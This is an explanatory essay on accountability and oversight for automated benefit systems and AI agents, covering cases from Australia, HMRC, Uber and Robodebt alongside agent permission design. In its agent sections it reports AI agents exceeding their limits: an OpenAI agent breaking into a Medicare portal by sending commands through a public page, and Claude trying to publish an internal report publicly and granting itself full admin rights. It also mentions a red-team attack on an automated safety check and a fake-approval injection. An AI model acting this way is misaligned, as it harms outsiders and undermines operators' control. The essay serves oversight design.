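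It took DEWR almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department knew enough to act once it had draft legal advice in March 2024, and that by waiting it passed the risk to job seekers. A stop rule agreed in advance would have helped, because officials in a legal dispute can always find a reason to wait for final advice. The restart has been much more careful. DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* made it conditional on assurance work and system tests. Two kinds of decision resumed on 26 October 2026, and DEWR expects the rest to follow in early 2027.

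The software worked the same way in 2023 as it had in 2021, so a search for technical faults alone would have found nothing. Maintenance also requires someone to check the system against the law whenever the law changes.

### Policy changes that nobody approved

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit and has to stop paying most claimants who move abroad. In 2024 it ran a pilot that matched claimants against Home Office travel records. Experienced staff first checked payroll data for signs that claimants still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments and opened enquiries into 3,656 claimants, of whom 61% turned out to be ineligible.

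The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the wider rollout went badly. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process because HMRC had assigned temporary workers who lacked the experience to do the check. The travel data also changed, from covering absences in the past 12 months to covering those in the past five years. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout began. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments of many eligible parents.

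People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland looked as if they had never returned. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, HMRC's chief executive John-Paul Marks (2026) reports that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under investigation were eligible. A count by region would have revealed the pattern, even though an enquiry officer with one such file would have seen only an odd journey.

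The National Audit Office found that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and HMRC said its staff had felt empowered to make these decisions. The staff were making the kind of everyday adjustment that Seaver describes. But moving one check determined which families would lose money while they proved their case, and nobody responsible for that policy had approved the change.

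A sensible rule would classify changes by their effect on people rather than their technical size. Any change that makes more people lose a payment, or lose it sooner, should need a senior official's approval first. Changes that restore payments could go ahead at once and be approved afterwards. HMRC needed that speed in autumn 2025, when it brought back a simplified payroll check and restarted some payments automatically within weeks.

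When HMRC resumed the exercise in March 2026, it limited new cases to 50 a week at first, so that a remaining fault could affect only a few families. It also moved the payroll check back to the start of the process and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. The month makes a false match much less harmful, even if the matching does not improve.

### Late and missing results

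In December 2025, 8% of the closed cases in the first HMRC rollout had ended in a finding of ineligibility. By February 2026 the share was 41%, and by July 39%. Eligible parents had presumably replied quickly, while HMRC took months to close the cases of people who didn't reply. A manager who judged the rollout in December would have thought it almost useless.

The same caution applies to the second rollout, where HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 enquiries. Marks writes that almost half of the closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, an apparent improvement on 39%. That share could still change substantially as HMRC closes the remaining enquiries.

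The people who maintain a system never learn the results of some of its decisions. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, the office's records will show a correct refusal. Removing human reviewers leaves even more results unknown. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if radiologists stop reading the X-rays an AI classes as normal, a hospital can no longer learn from cases where they disagree with the AI. The article suggests having radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays.

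When errors are rare, random checks take a long time to show whether a repair has worked. The benefits office's weekly sample of 50 unreviewed files would contain about one error every two weeks before the wage repair and about one every three weeks after it. The office would need many months to confirm from the sample alone that the repair had worked. It can find out much faster by rerunning old files in which staff have already identified the wage error, though this won't reveal any new fault the repair has caused elsewhere.

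### Harm that comes before the repair

Staff often learn of a fault from errors that have already hurt someone. HMRC could backdate Child Benefit for parents whose payments it had wrongly suspended, but they still went without the money for a time. The Australian job seekers whose payments were cancelled were worse off because the unemployment payment is already below the poverty line. DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, four and a half years after the law changed. Compensation can't give someone back a home they lost while waiting for it. However well an office maintains its software, a person should examine any decision that could do that kind of damage if wrong before it takes effect, or the office should at least delay the decision long enough for the claimant to object.

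A lower error rate also doesn't satisfy a person's claim to have their own case heard. In Australia, adjusting a threshold could not have made the cancellations lawful, because the law required someone to consider each person's situation. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) therefore promised that human decision-makers would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. Repairing that system consists largely of adding proper case review.

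The drop in the benefits office's errors from 116 to 81 does not help the people whose claims are among the 81. Each of them needs an official who will reopen the file and can change the result. That official should also report the mistake to the people who maintain the software, because other claimants may have lost money for the same reason without complaining.

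## Limiting what an AI agent may do

A benefits office can list the kinds of decision its software makes and check each for faults. Nobody has such a list for an AI agent, because the agent chooses its own steps, but its deployer can decide which steps are possible. A bounded role is a fixed set of tasks, permissions and limits within which an agent may act without asking for approval. People can then review the few actions outside the role instead of approving every action.

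### A bounded role for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 100 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. "Keep customers happy about refunds" would be a poor definition of the task, because an agent could do that by paying everyone double. A better one is to check each request against the shop's published policy, pay the refunds that clearly qualify, and pass the rest to staff. The shop might divide the agent's actions like this, with invented figures:

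| Area | Permitted | Needs a person's approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Read the order and messages of the customer who wrote | Open that customer's full purchase history | Change an address or payment details |
| Payments | Refund up to €50 per order to the card that paid | Larger refunds, late requests, refunds to many customers at once | Pay any other card or account |
| Refusals | Draft a refusal | Send a refusal | Close a request without a reply |
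| Messages | Send standard replies to that customer | Admit fault or promise compensation | Write to anyone else |
| Its own controls | Pause and hand a case to staff | Restart after a stop | Change its limits, permissions or logs |

The shop should build these limits into its payment system and databases, not just write them into the agent's instructions. A customer might falsely claim in an email that a manager has already approved a €500 refund, and a language model may act on it. A payment system that rejects any refund above €50 without a staff member's approval would still block the payment.

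The agent should also have only the permissions its task requires, and some permissions are much broader than they look. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules such as one letting it run any Python program without asking. Such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic regards these rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command.

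A stricter method is a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. This takes little work for a refund agent that does the same job every day, but much more for a coding agent whose tasks change every hour.

Whether an action needs approval depends largely on how hard it is to undo. Staff can throw away a draft, but they can't unsend a message, and recovering money from a stranger's card is slow at best. Delaying some actions makes them easier to reverse. If the shop holds refunds for an hour, staff who notice a fault can cancel the last hour's payments. Refusals also need approval, because the shop, like the benefits office, may never hear from someone it wrongly refused.

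The limit in the table applies to the whole order, because an agent could stay under a limit on single payments by paying €200 in four parts. The shop also needs a limit on the daily total. If ordinary refunds come to about €1,500 a day, it might set this limit at €2,000. A fault that lasts all weekend could then cost €4,000 if the limit resets at midnight, but only €2,000 if the agent stays off until a person restarts it. EU rules require such a restart for some trading algorithms. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong, such as on a busy day after Christmas.

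If 20 of the 100 daily requests need approval and each takes six minutes, one employee spends two hours a day on them. If the shop cut the payment limit to €10 and 70 requests needed approval, the work would take seven hours, and the employee would probably start to skim.

The log should record what the customer asked for, which records the agent opened, what it did and who approved it. It should also record the attempts that the shop's systems blocked, because these can reveal a problem before any attempt succeeds. The agent needs its own account so that staff can tell its actions from an employee's, and it must not be able to edit the log.

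Stopping the agent also takes planning. If it halts after paying a refund but before marking the order as refunded, it may pay again on its next run. A safe stop blocks new refunds, lets a payment in progress finish, withdraws the agent's access and gives staff a list of open cases. Each refund can also carry a unique number so that the payment system rejects duplicates.

### What people approve and reject

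Claude Code users seem to take approving a plan more seriously than approving a single action. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. This is probably because a plan describes how the agent would do the whole task, usually in ordinary language, and users have opinions about that, while permission requests come dozens of times and each show one technical command.

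Neither figure measures how often users catch harmful actions, though. Most commands are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. Someone who rejects a plan may just prefer a different method. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have done damage, or how many damaging plans users approved.

A plan also can't cover what the agent will do when a step fails. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. A person who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect Claude to try to make it public.

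Approving plans therefore seems most useful when software can then enforce them. For example, if the shop recalls a faulty kettle, the agent might propose refunding all 400 buyers €35 each. A manager can check the list of orders and the total of €14,000, and the payment system can then allow only those refunds. If the agent later finds 60 more buyers, it has to ask for approval again.

A February 2026 Anthropic study found that people change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation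 is that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise better. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that the product asks users to approve every action by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. According to The Decoder, people stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases.

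Harder tasks also had less human oversight. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. An employer who relies on these prompts as a safeguard should lock the settings centrally, because otherwise the staff who find the prompts most annoying will be the first to turn them off.

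### Automated checks in place of routine approvals

Software can take over the routine approvals. Before each action runs, an automated check assesses whether the action fits the user's request, whether it is reversible and whether it would affect anything outside the agent's workspace. The check in Claude Code is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to outsiders. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

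Such a check can enforce a boundary that nobody wrote down precisely. In another incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch, which a fixed rule would have done only if someone had foreseen that particular role.

But the check can be wrong, and improving it can introduce new mistakes. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check with invented examples, Anthropic strengthened it. On a new set of attacks, the new version stopped about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The shop should therefore keep its €50 limit in the payment system even if it also buys an automated check.

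In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also compared the two methods in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks.

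These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in ordinary use. The comparison also depends on how often Anthropic's systems flag each kind of session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then appear in about 6 manual sessions and 7 automated ones, so automated sessions would no longer have the lower rate. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. The result is consistent with the experiment and makes it harder to defend routine approvals as the safer choice, but it doesn't establish that the automated check caused the difference.

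The refund table divides the work in the same way as Anthropic's advice that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Software handles the actions that a person would approve 97% of the time, and a person reviews the large refunds.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The case is useful because the agent's task was ordinary.

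*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on government emails, reports that the agent had been told to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through a public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, personal information or credentials.

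A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because the agent got in through a public page. The limits also had to cover what the agent could do there, for example by letting it read published tables but not send commands to the server. The failed attempt at the Institute was another chance to intervene. If an agent has to stop and report when it is denied access, a person can decide what happens next before it tries elsewhere.

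The boundary has to apply during development as well. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed the government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". An agent with internet access can harm outsiders as easily in a test as in deployment, so a company should not relax the rules for an agent just because no customer will ever use it.

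OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach. Its security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. The company evidently had records, but that many records help only if software searches them as they arrive and alerts someone.

OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the people affected. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings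 sooner.

The portal's weakness stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else could have found it. Investigating first has a purpose, since a vague warning can send another organisation's staff looking for a problem that doesn't exist. But a two-sentence message to the agency's security team in August would have been enough to start the repair.

The government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also faulted the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not cover this new kind of incident. Information Age reports that Australia now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing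 to notify the government "rapidly".

When deployers limit an agent's role, they should therefore specify whom they will tell if the agent exceeds those limits, how soon, and through which contact. If the refund agent sends a customer's details to someone else, for example, the deployer might tell the customer within a day, even if staff don't yet know why it happened.

### Singapore's framework and levels of autonomy

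In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. It advises them to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. To judge the risk, an organisation considers factors such as what data the agent can reach, whether it can change anything or only read, and whether people can reverse its actions. The framework reserves human approval for significant actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and warns that the people who give approval may be prone to automation bias.

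Other proposals sort agents into levels of autonomy. In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington defined five by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
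| 4 | Approver | Decides only in risky or pre-agreed situations |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off |

They treat the level as the designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still work at level 2. They also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

A buyer can quickly tell from an agent's level how much attention it will demand, but can learn little about the damage it can do. The refund agent works at level 4, and would stay there if the shop raised its limit from €50 to €5,000. A level 5 agent that can only read weather data is safer than a level 2 agent with access to the payroll. Singapore's approach is more helpful for setting up oversight because it is based on the agent's actions and their consequences. But it takes more work, and two organisations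 may assess the same agent differently.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international meeting in Singapore, take an approach closer to the framework than to the levels. Their ten principles for managing agents include least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. They acknowledge that the evidence and tools are much more mature for some principles than for others, and that arrangements for several interacting agents are among the least settled.

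### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. They favour agents that leave people some control, mainly because the more control people give up, the more ways a system can harm them, since an error can then spread through every tool and account the system can reach. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people avoided disaster by checking other warning systems.

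The example is a stronger argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons than for involving them in every agent's work. The officers had independent evidence and strong reason to examine it, unlike someone approving an agent's sixtieth command of the afternoon.

Supporters of wider delegation build on that difference. The Decoder reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring approval of every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic also believes that current models could handle more independence than users give them. Delegation has practical benefits too. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted automated checks completed about 25% more code changes, although the keenest and most productive teams may have adopted them first. Anthropic sells agents and gains from longer unattended runs, so its enthusiasm should be treated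 with some caution. But independent research on attention supports much the same conclusion about routine approvals.

The evidence for delegation comes mostly from programming, which accounted for nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's February study. Reid and colleagues call software something of an exception, since tests can check the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. Refunds fall in between. Customers will complain about a missing refund but rarely about one that is too large, so the shop would have to look for overpayments itself.

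The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An agent that works for eight hours without consulting anyone is not fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense if it can't bypass the limits on its payments, data and network access. The shop could give the refund agent more freedom in the same way, by raising the €50 limit to €100 once a random sample of its refunds shows few errors, and lowering it again if errors increase.

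Supporters of delegation haven't shown any benefit from letting an agent remove its own limits. The shop can get almost everything it wants from the agent without that, and an agent that can raise its own spending limit can undo every other precaution in the table. A strict ban on such agents would still be hard to enforce, because developers can build them for internal tests, where no customer or certifier sees them. The Medicare agent, for example, was never on sale. Rules about full autonomy would therefore have to cover internal tests, and inspectors would need access to the permissions that developers give their agents there.

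## Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose the shop's refund agent sends refunds to 40 wrong customers over a weekend without breaking any of its limits. Someone has to find out why, recover the money and explain the delay to the customers still waiting for their refunds. If nobody had both the knowledge and the control to be fairly held responsible for the harm, there is an accountability gap. The shop might then write the loss off as bad luck, or blame an employee who could not have prevented it.

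### Matthias's argument

The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn make such gaps unavoidable. His argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
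3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Society can't realistically do without such machines, and people can't supervise all of them, because some work too fast or have more information than any supervisor.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

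The third premise is too weak to support the conclusion. Nobody could have predicted this particular wait, but the maker knew that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting and could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He also says that a known success rate doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. That is true of a single error, but whoever accepted the error rate can still be held responsible for that decision.

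Nearly twenty years later, Matthias emphasized power more than prediction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

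| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | A self-driving car crashes in a way that nobody involved could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to one another | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with software |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision and face consequences for it | A contractor won't disclose why its software stopped people's benefits |
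| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | A manager looks only at a product's technical benefits |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Compensation helps the victim of the car crash but wouldn't explain the patient's diagnosis, and explaining the diagnosis wouldn't make the manager care about side effects. Active responsibility is the most useful of the four for someone setting up oversight, because it concerns harm that hasn't happened yet.

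Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. In a traditional benefits office, a caseworker uses discretion and the claimant can ask them about it. Once the office automates its decisions, even with a few simple rules, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who turn the law into code, and the claimant will probably never meet them.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies those barriers to machine learning.

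The barrier of "many hands" arises because so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to have caused the harm. Machine learning adds more contributors, since a company may build its product on a model that another company trained for general use. If the model works badly for one group, the fault may lie with the people who chose the training data or with those who used the model for a purpose it didn't suit.

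Developers can also dismiss errors as "bugs" that no one could have avoided, or make the computer a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses someone's cancer, its developers can say they always expected some errors. If it does worse than 94%, they can call the difference a bug. Either way, nobody explains why 94% was good enough or who agreed to it. The public may blame the software too. Lima and colleagues report a study in which people blamed software that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

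The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong rights over their software and data but disclaim responsibility for harm in their terms of service. They also cite trade secrecy to keep auditors out.

These barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists treated unfair discrimination by models trained on biased data as a problem they had to solve, rather than as unavoidable, and built training methods to reduce it. Cooper and colleagues would like to see the same attitude towards other harms.

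They also describe a newer tactic, in which a manufacturer scapegoats the human user. They say Tesla, for example, has blamed drivers for misusing Autopilot after accidents.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which people hold someone responsible who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business. This can happen by accident or by design.

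The idea of a crumple zone does not excuse every operator. Someone who could easily have prevented the harm deserves some of the blame, even if others deserve more. Whether a person has become a crumple zone depends on how their share of the blame compares with their share of the control.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

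The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to prevent needless emergency braking. During that second the car neither braked hard nor warned Vasquez, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

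Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone, and the investigators found that she had looked down towards it for about a third of the drive. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that it would not interfere with Uber's own software. Some months earlier the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings for inattention, and it had no dedicated safety manager.

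The Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did contributed to the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

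Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the legal process relied on too narrow a notion of control. Vasquez had some control, since she would probably have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road. But attention fades on uneventful shifts, and Uber could have expected this. It removed the second person who might have noticed, and it rarely checked whether the remaining one was alert. Vasquez was therefore partly at fault, but as the only criminal defendant she was also a moral crumple zone.

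Matthias's argument doesn't fit this case, because none of the Board's findings depends on the software having learned something unexpected on the road. People chose the one-second delay, the single driver and the disabled brakes, and could have foreseen the danger of each.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving away from the person in the car. The government must first authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, a process that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls "effectively a driving test" for vehicles. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must keep the vehicle safe and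 legal. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and the company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives them false safety information. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

This puts the duty on an organisation that can change the software and pay for the change. The user-in-charge keeps duties that a passenger can perform, such as making sure the car is insured. They must also take over when the car signals them to. If they don't respond within a set time, even because they weren't paying attention, they lose the immunity, but the car has to give them enough warning.

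The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez. Its immunity covers authorised vehicles, and a prototype that needs someone to watch the road constantly could not have passed the test for authorisation. A company can therefore still put a person in her position during trials. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Robodebt, a gap without machine learning

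Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to calculate welfare debts. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and spent the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Robodebt divided the year's earnings by 26 and counted A$1,000 as income for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. It therefore calculated that the person had been overpaid and had to repay some of the money. To prove otherwise, people often had to find payslips several years old.

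Officials had good reason to know that this was wrong. In 2014 government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income, but the proposal ministers received the next year did not make this clear. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled against such debts. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept sending the notices. It did not concede in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

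The people in government who knew what was wrong with Robodebt were mostly not the people who had the power to stop it. The lawyers who understood the problem could not end the scheme. Phone staff had no authority to change the calculation, even when they heard from people who owed nothing. Ministers could have stopped the scheme, but they said nobody had warned them. A transparent algorithm would not have solved this, because officials already understood the one they had.

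### Developer, integrator and deployer

When an organisation buys an AI agent, knowledge and control are usually spread over several companies. Reed and colleagues distinguish the developer that trains a model, the "deployer" that adapts it for a purpose, and the "user" that puts it to work. The EU's AI Act calls the last of these the deployer, so "integrator" is a clearer name for the company in the middle. For the refund agent, the split might look like this:

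| Company | What it knows best | What it may not know | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | The model's limits and known failures | That anyone uses the model for refunds | Training and updates of the model |
| Integrator that builds the refund agent | How the model connects to the payment system | Failures the developer hasn't disclosed; the shop's unwritten customs | Instructions, tools and automated checks |
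| Deployer (the shop) | Its customers, its refund policy and the damage an error would do | Weaknesses that the other two have found or created | Spending limits, reviewers, and whether to use the agent at all |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons a warning may never reach the company at the end of the chain. A supplier may keep a weakness confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know about it. The risk may arise only when the parts are combined. For instance, the developer might have tested the model on refund policies in English, and the integrator might have added a translation tool that sometimes drops the word "not". Each product works reasonably well by itself, and the shop is the first to use them together on a policy written in Polish.

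Regulators still tend to hold the organisation that deploys a system responsible. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model had caused the problem. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. That seems right, since otherwise an organisation could escape the law by choosing software it doesn't understand.

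But this approach gives organisations a reason to avoid finding out. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that barely monitors its system can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors closely collects evidence against itself and has to act on it. A regulator can counter this by treating failure to monitor as itself a fault. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated organisation primarily responsible, but also give suppliers duties based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

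### A theorem about unassignable responsibility

Some groups of people and AI agents cannot assign responsibility properly at all, according to Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. Their theorem divides the responsibility for an outcome into shares and requires the shares to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only participants who affected the outcome have a share.
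- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and agents form a loop, for example when an agent adjusts its proposals to a reviewer's decisions and the reviewer responds to the new proposals. Each agent gets an autonomy score, which multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If the lowest score in the loop is Λ, then according to the theorem no participant can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of *n* participants can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is below 100% whenever

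Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. At a score of 0.70, the shares add up to at most 3 × 30% = 90%, so at least 10% belongs to nobody.

Real organisations don't fit this model well. The theorem concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. In the shop, the manager who set the €50 limit and the integrator who built the agent both affect the refunds, so they could take on the missing 10%.

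The foreseeability bound is also much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose two careless drivers collide, and each had one chance in 10,000 of causing that crash. The bound would let them bear at most 0.02% of the responsibility between them, even though no AI was involved. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm and guarded against it. The bound therefore rules out a full allocation of responsibility for rare accidents, however little autonomy the agents have. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that a proper allocation exists below their threshold, but only by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%.

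Their own examples don't reach the threshold of 0.67 either. An imagined hospital scores 0.175 and an imagined trading firm 0.621. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 computer-generated groups, which confirms that the formulas are consistent but not that any real organisation has the problem. They say the next step is to measure autonomy in working systems.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible together. When several defendants cause one indivisible harm, courts already allow something similar by letting the victim claim the full amount from any of them. Under the theorem, software can also hold a share of the responsibility, but this doesn't help a victim because software can't pay or apologise.

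One piece of its design advice is still useful. An organisation can stop an agent from adapting to its reviewer while a decision is in progress. This removes the loop the theorem depends on and makes it easier to find out afterwards who contributed what.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven answered Matthias in 2018 with two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the people, software and rules together to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can and can't do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and be able to fulfil the role.

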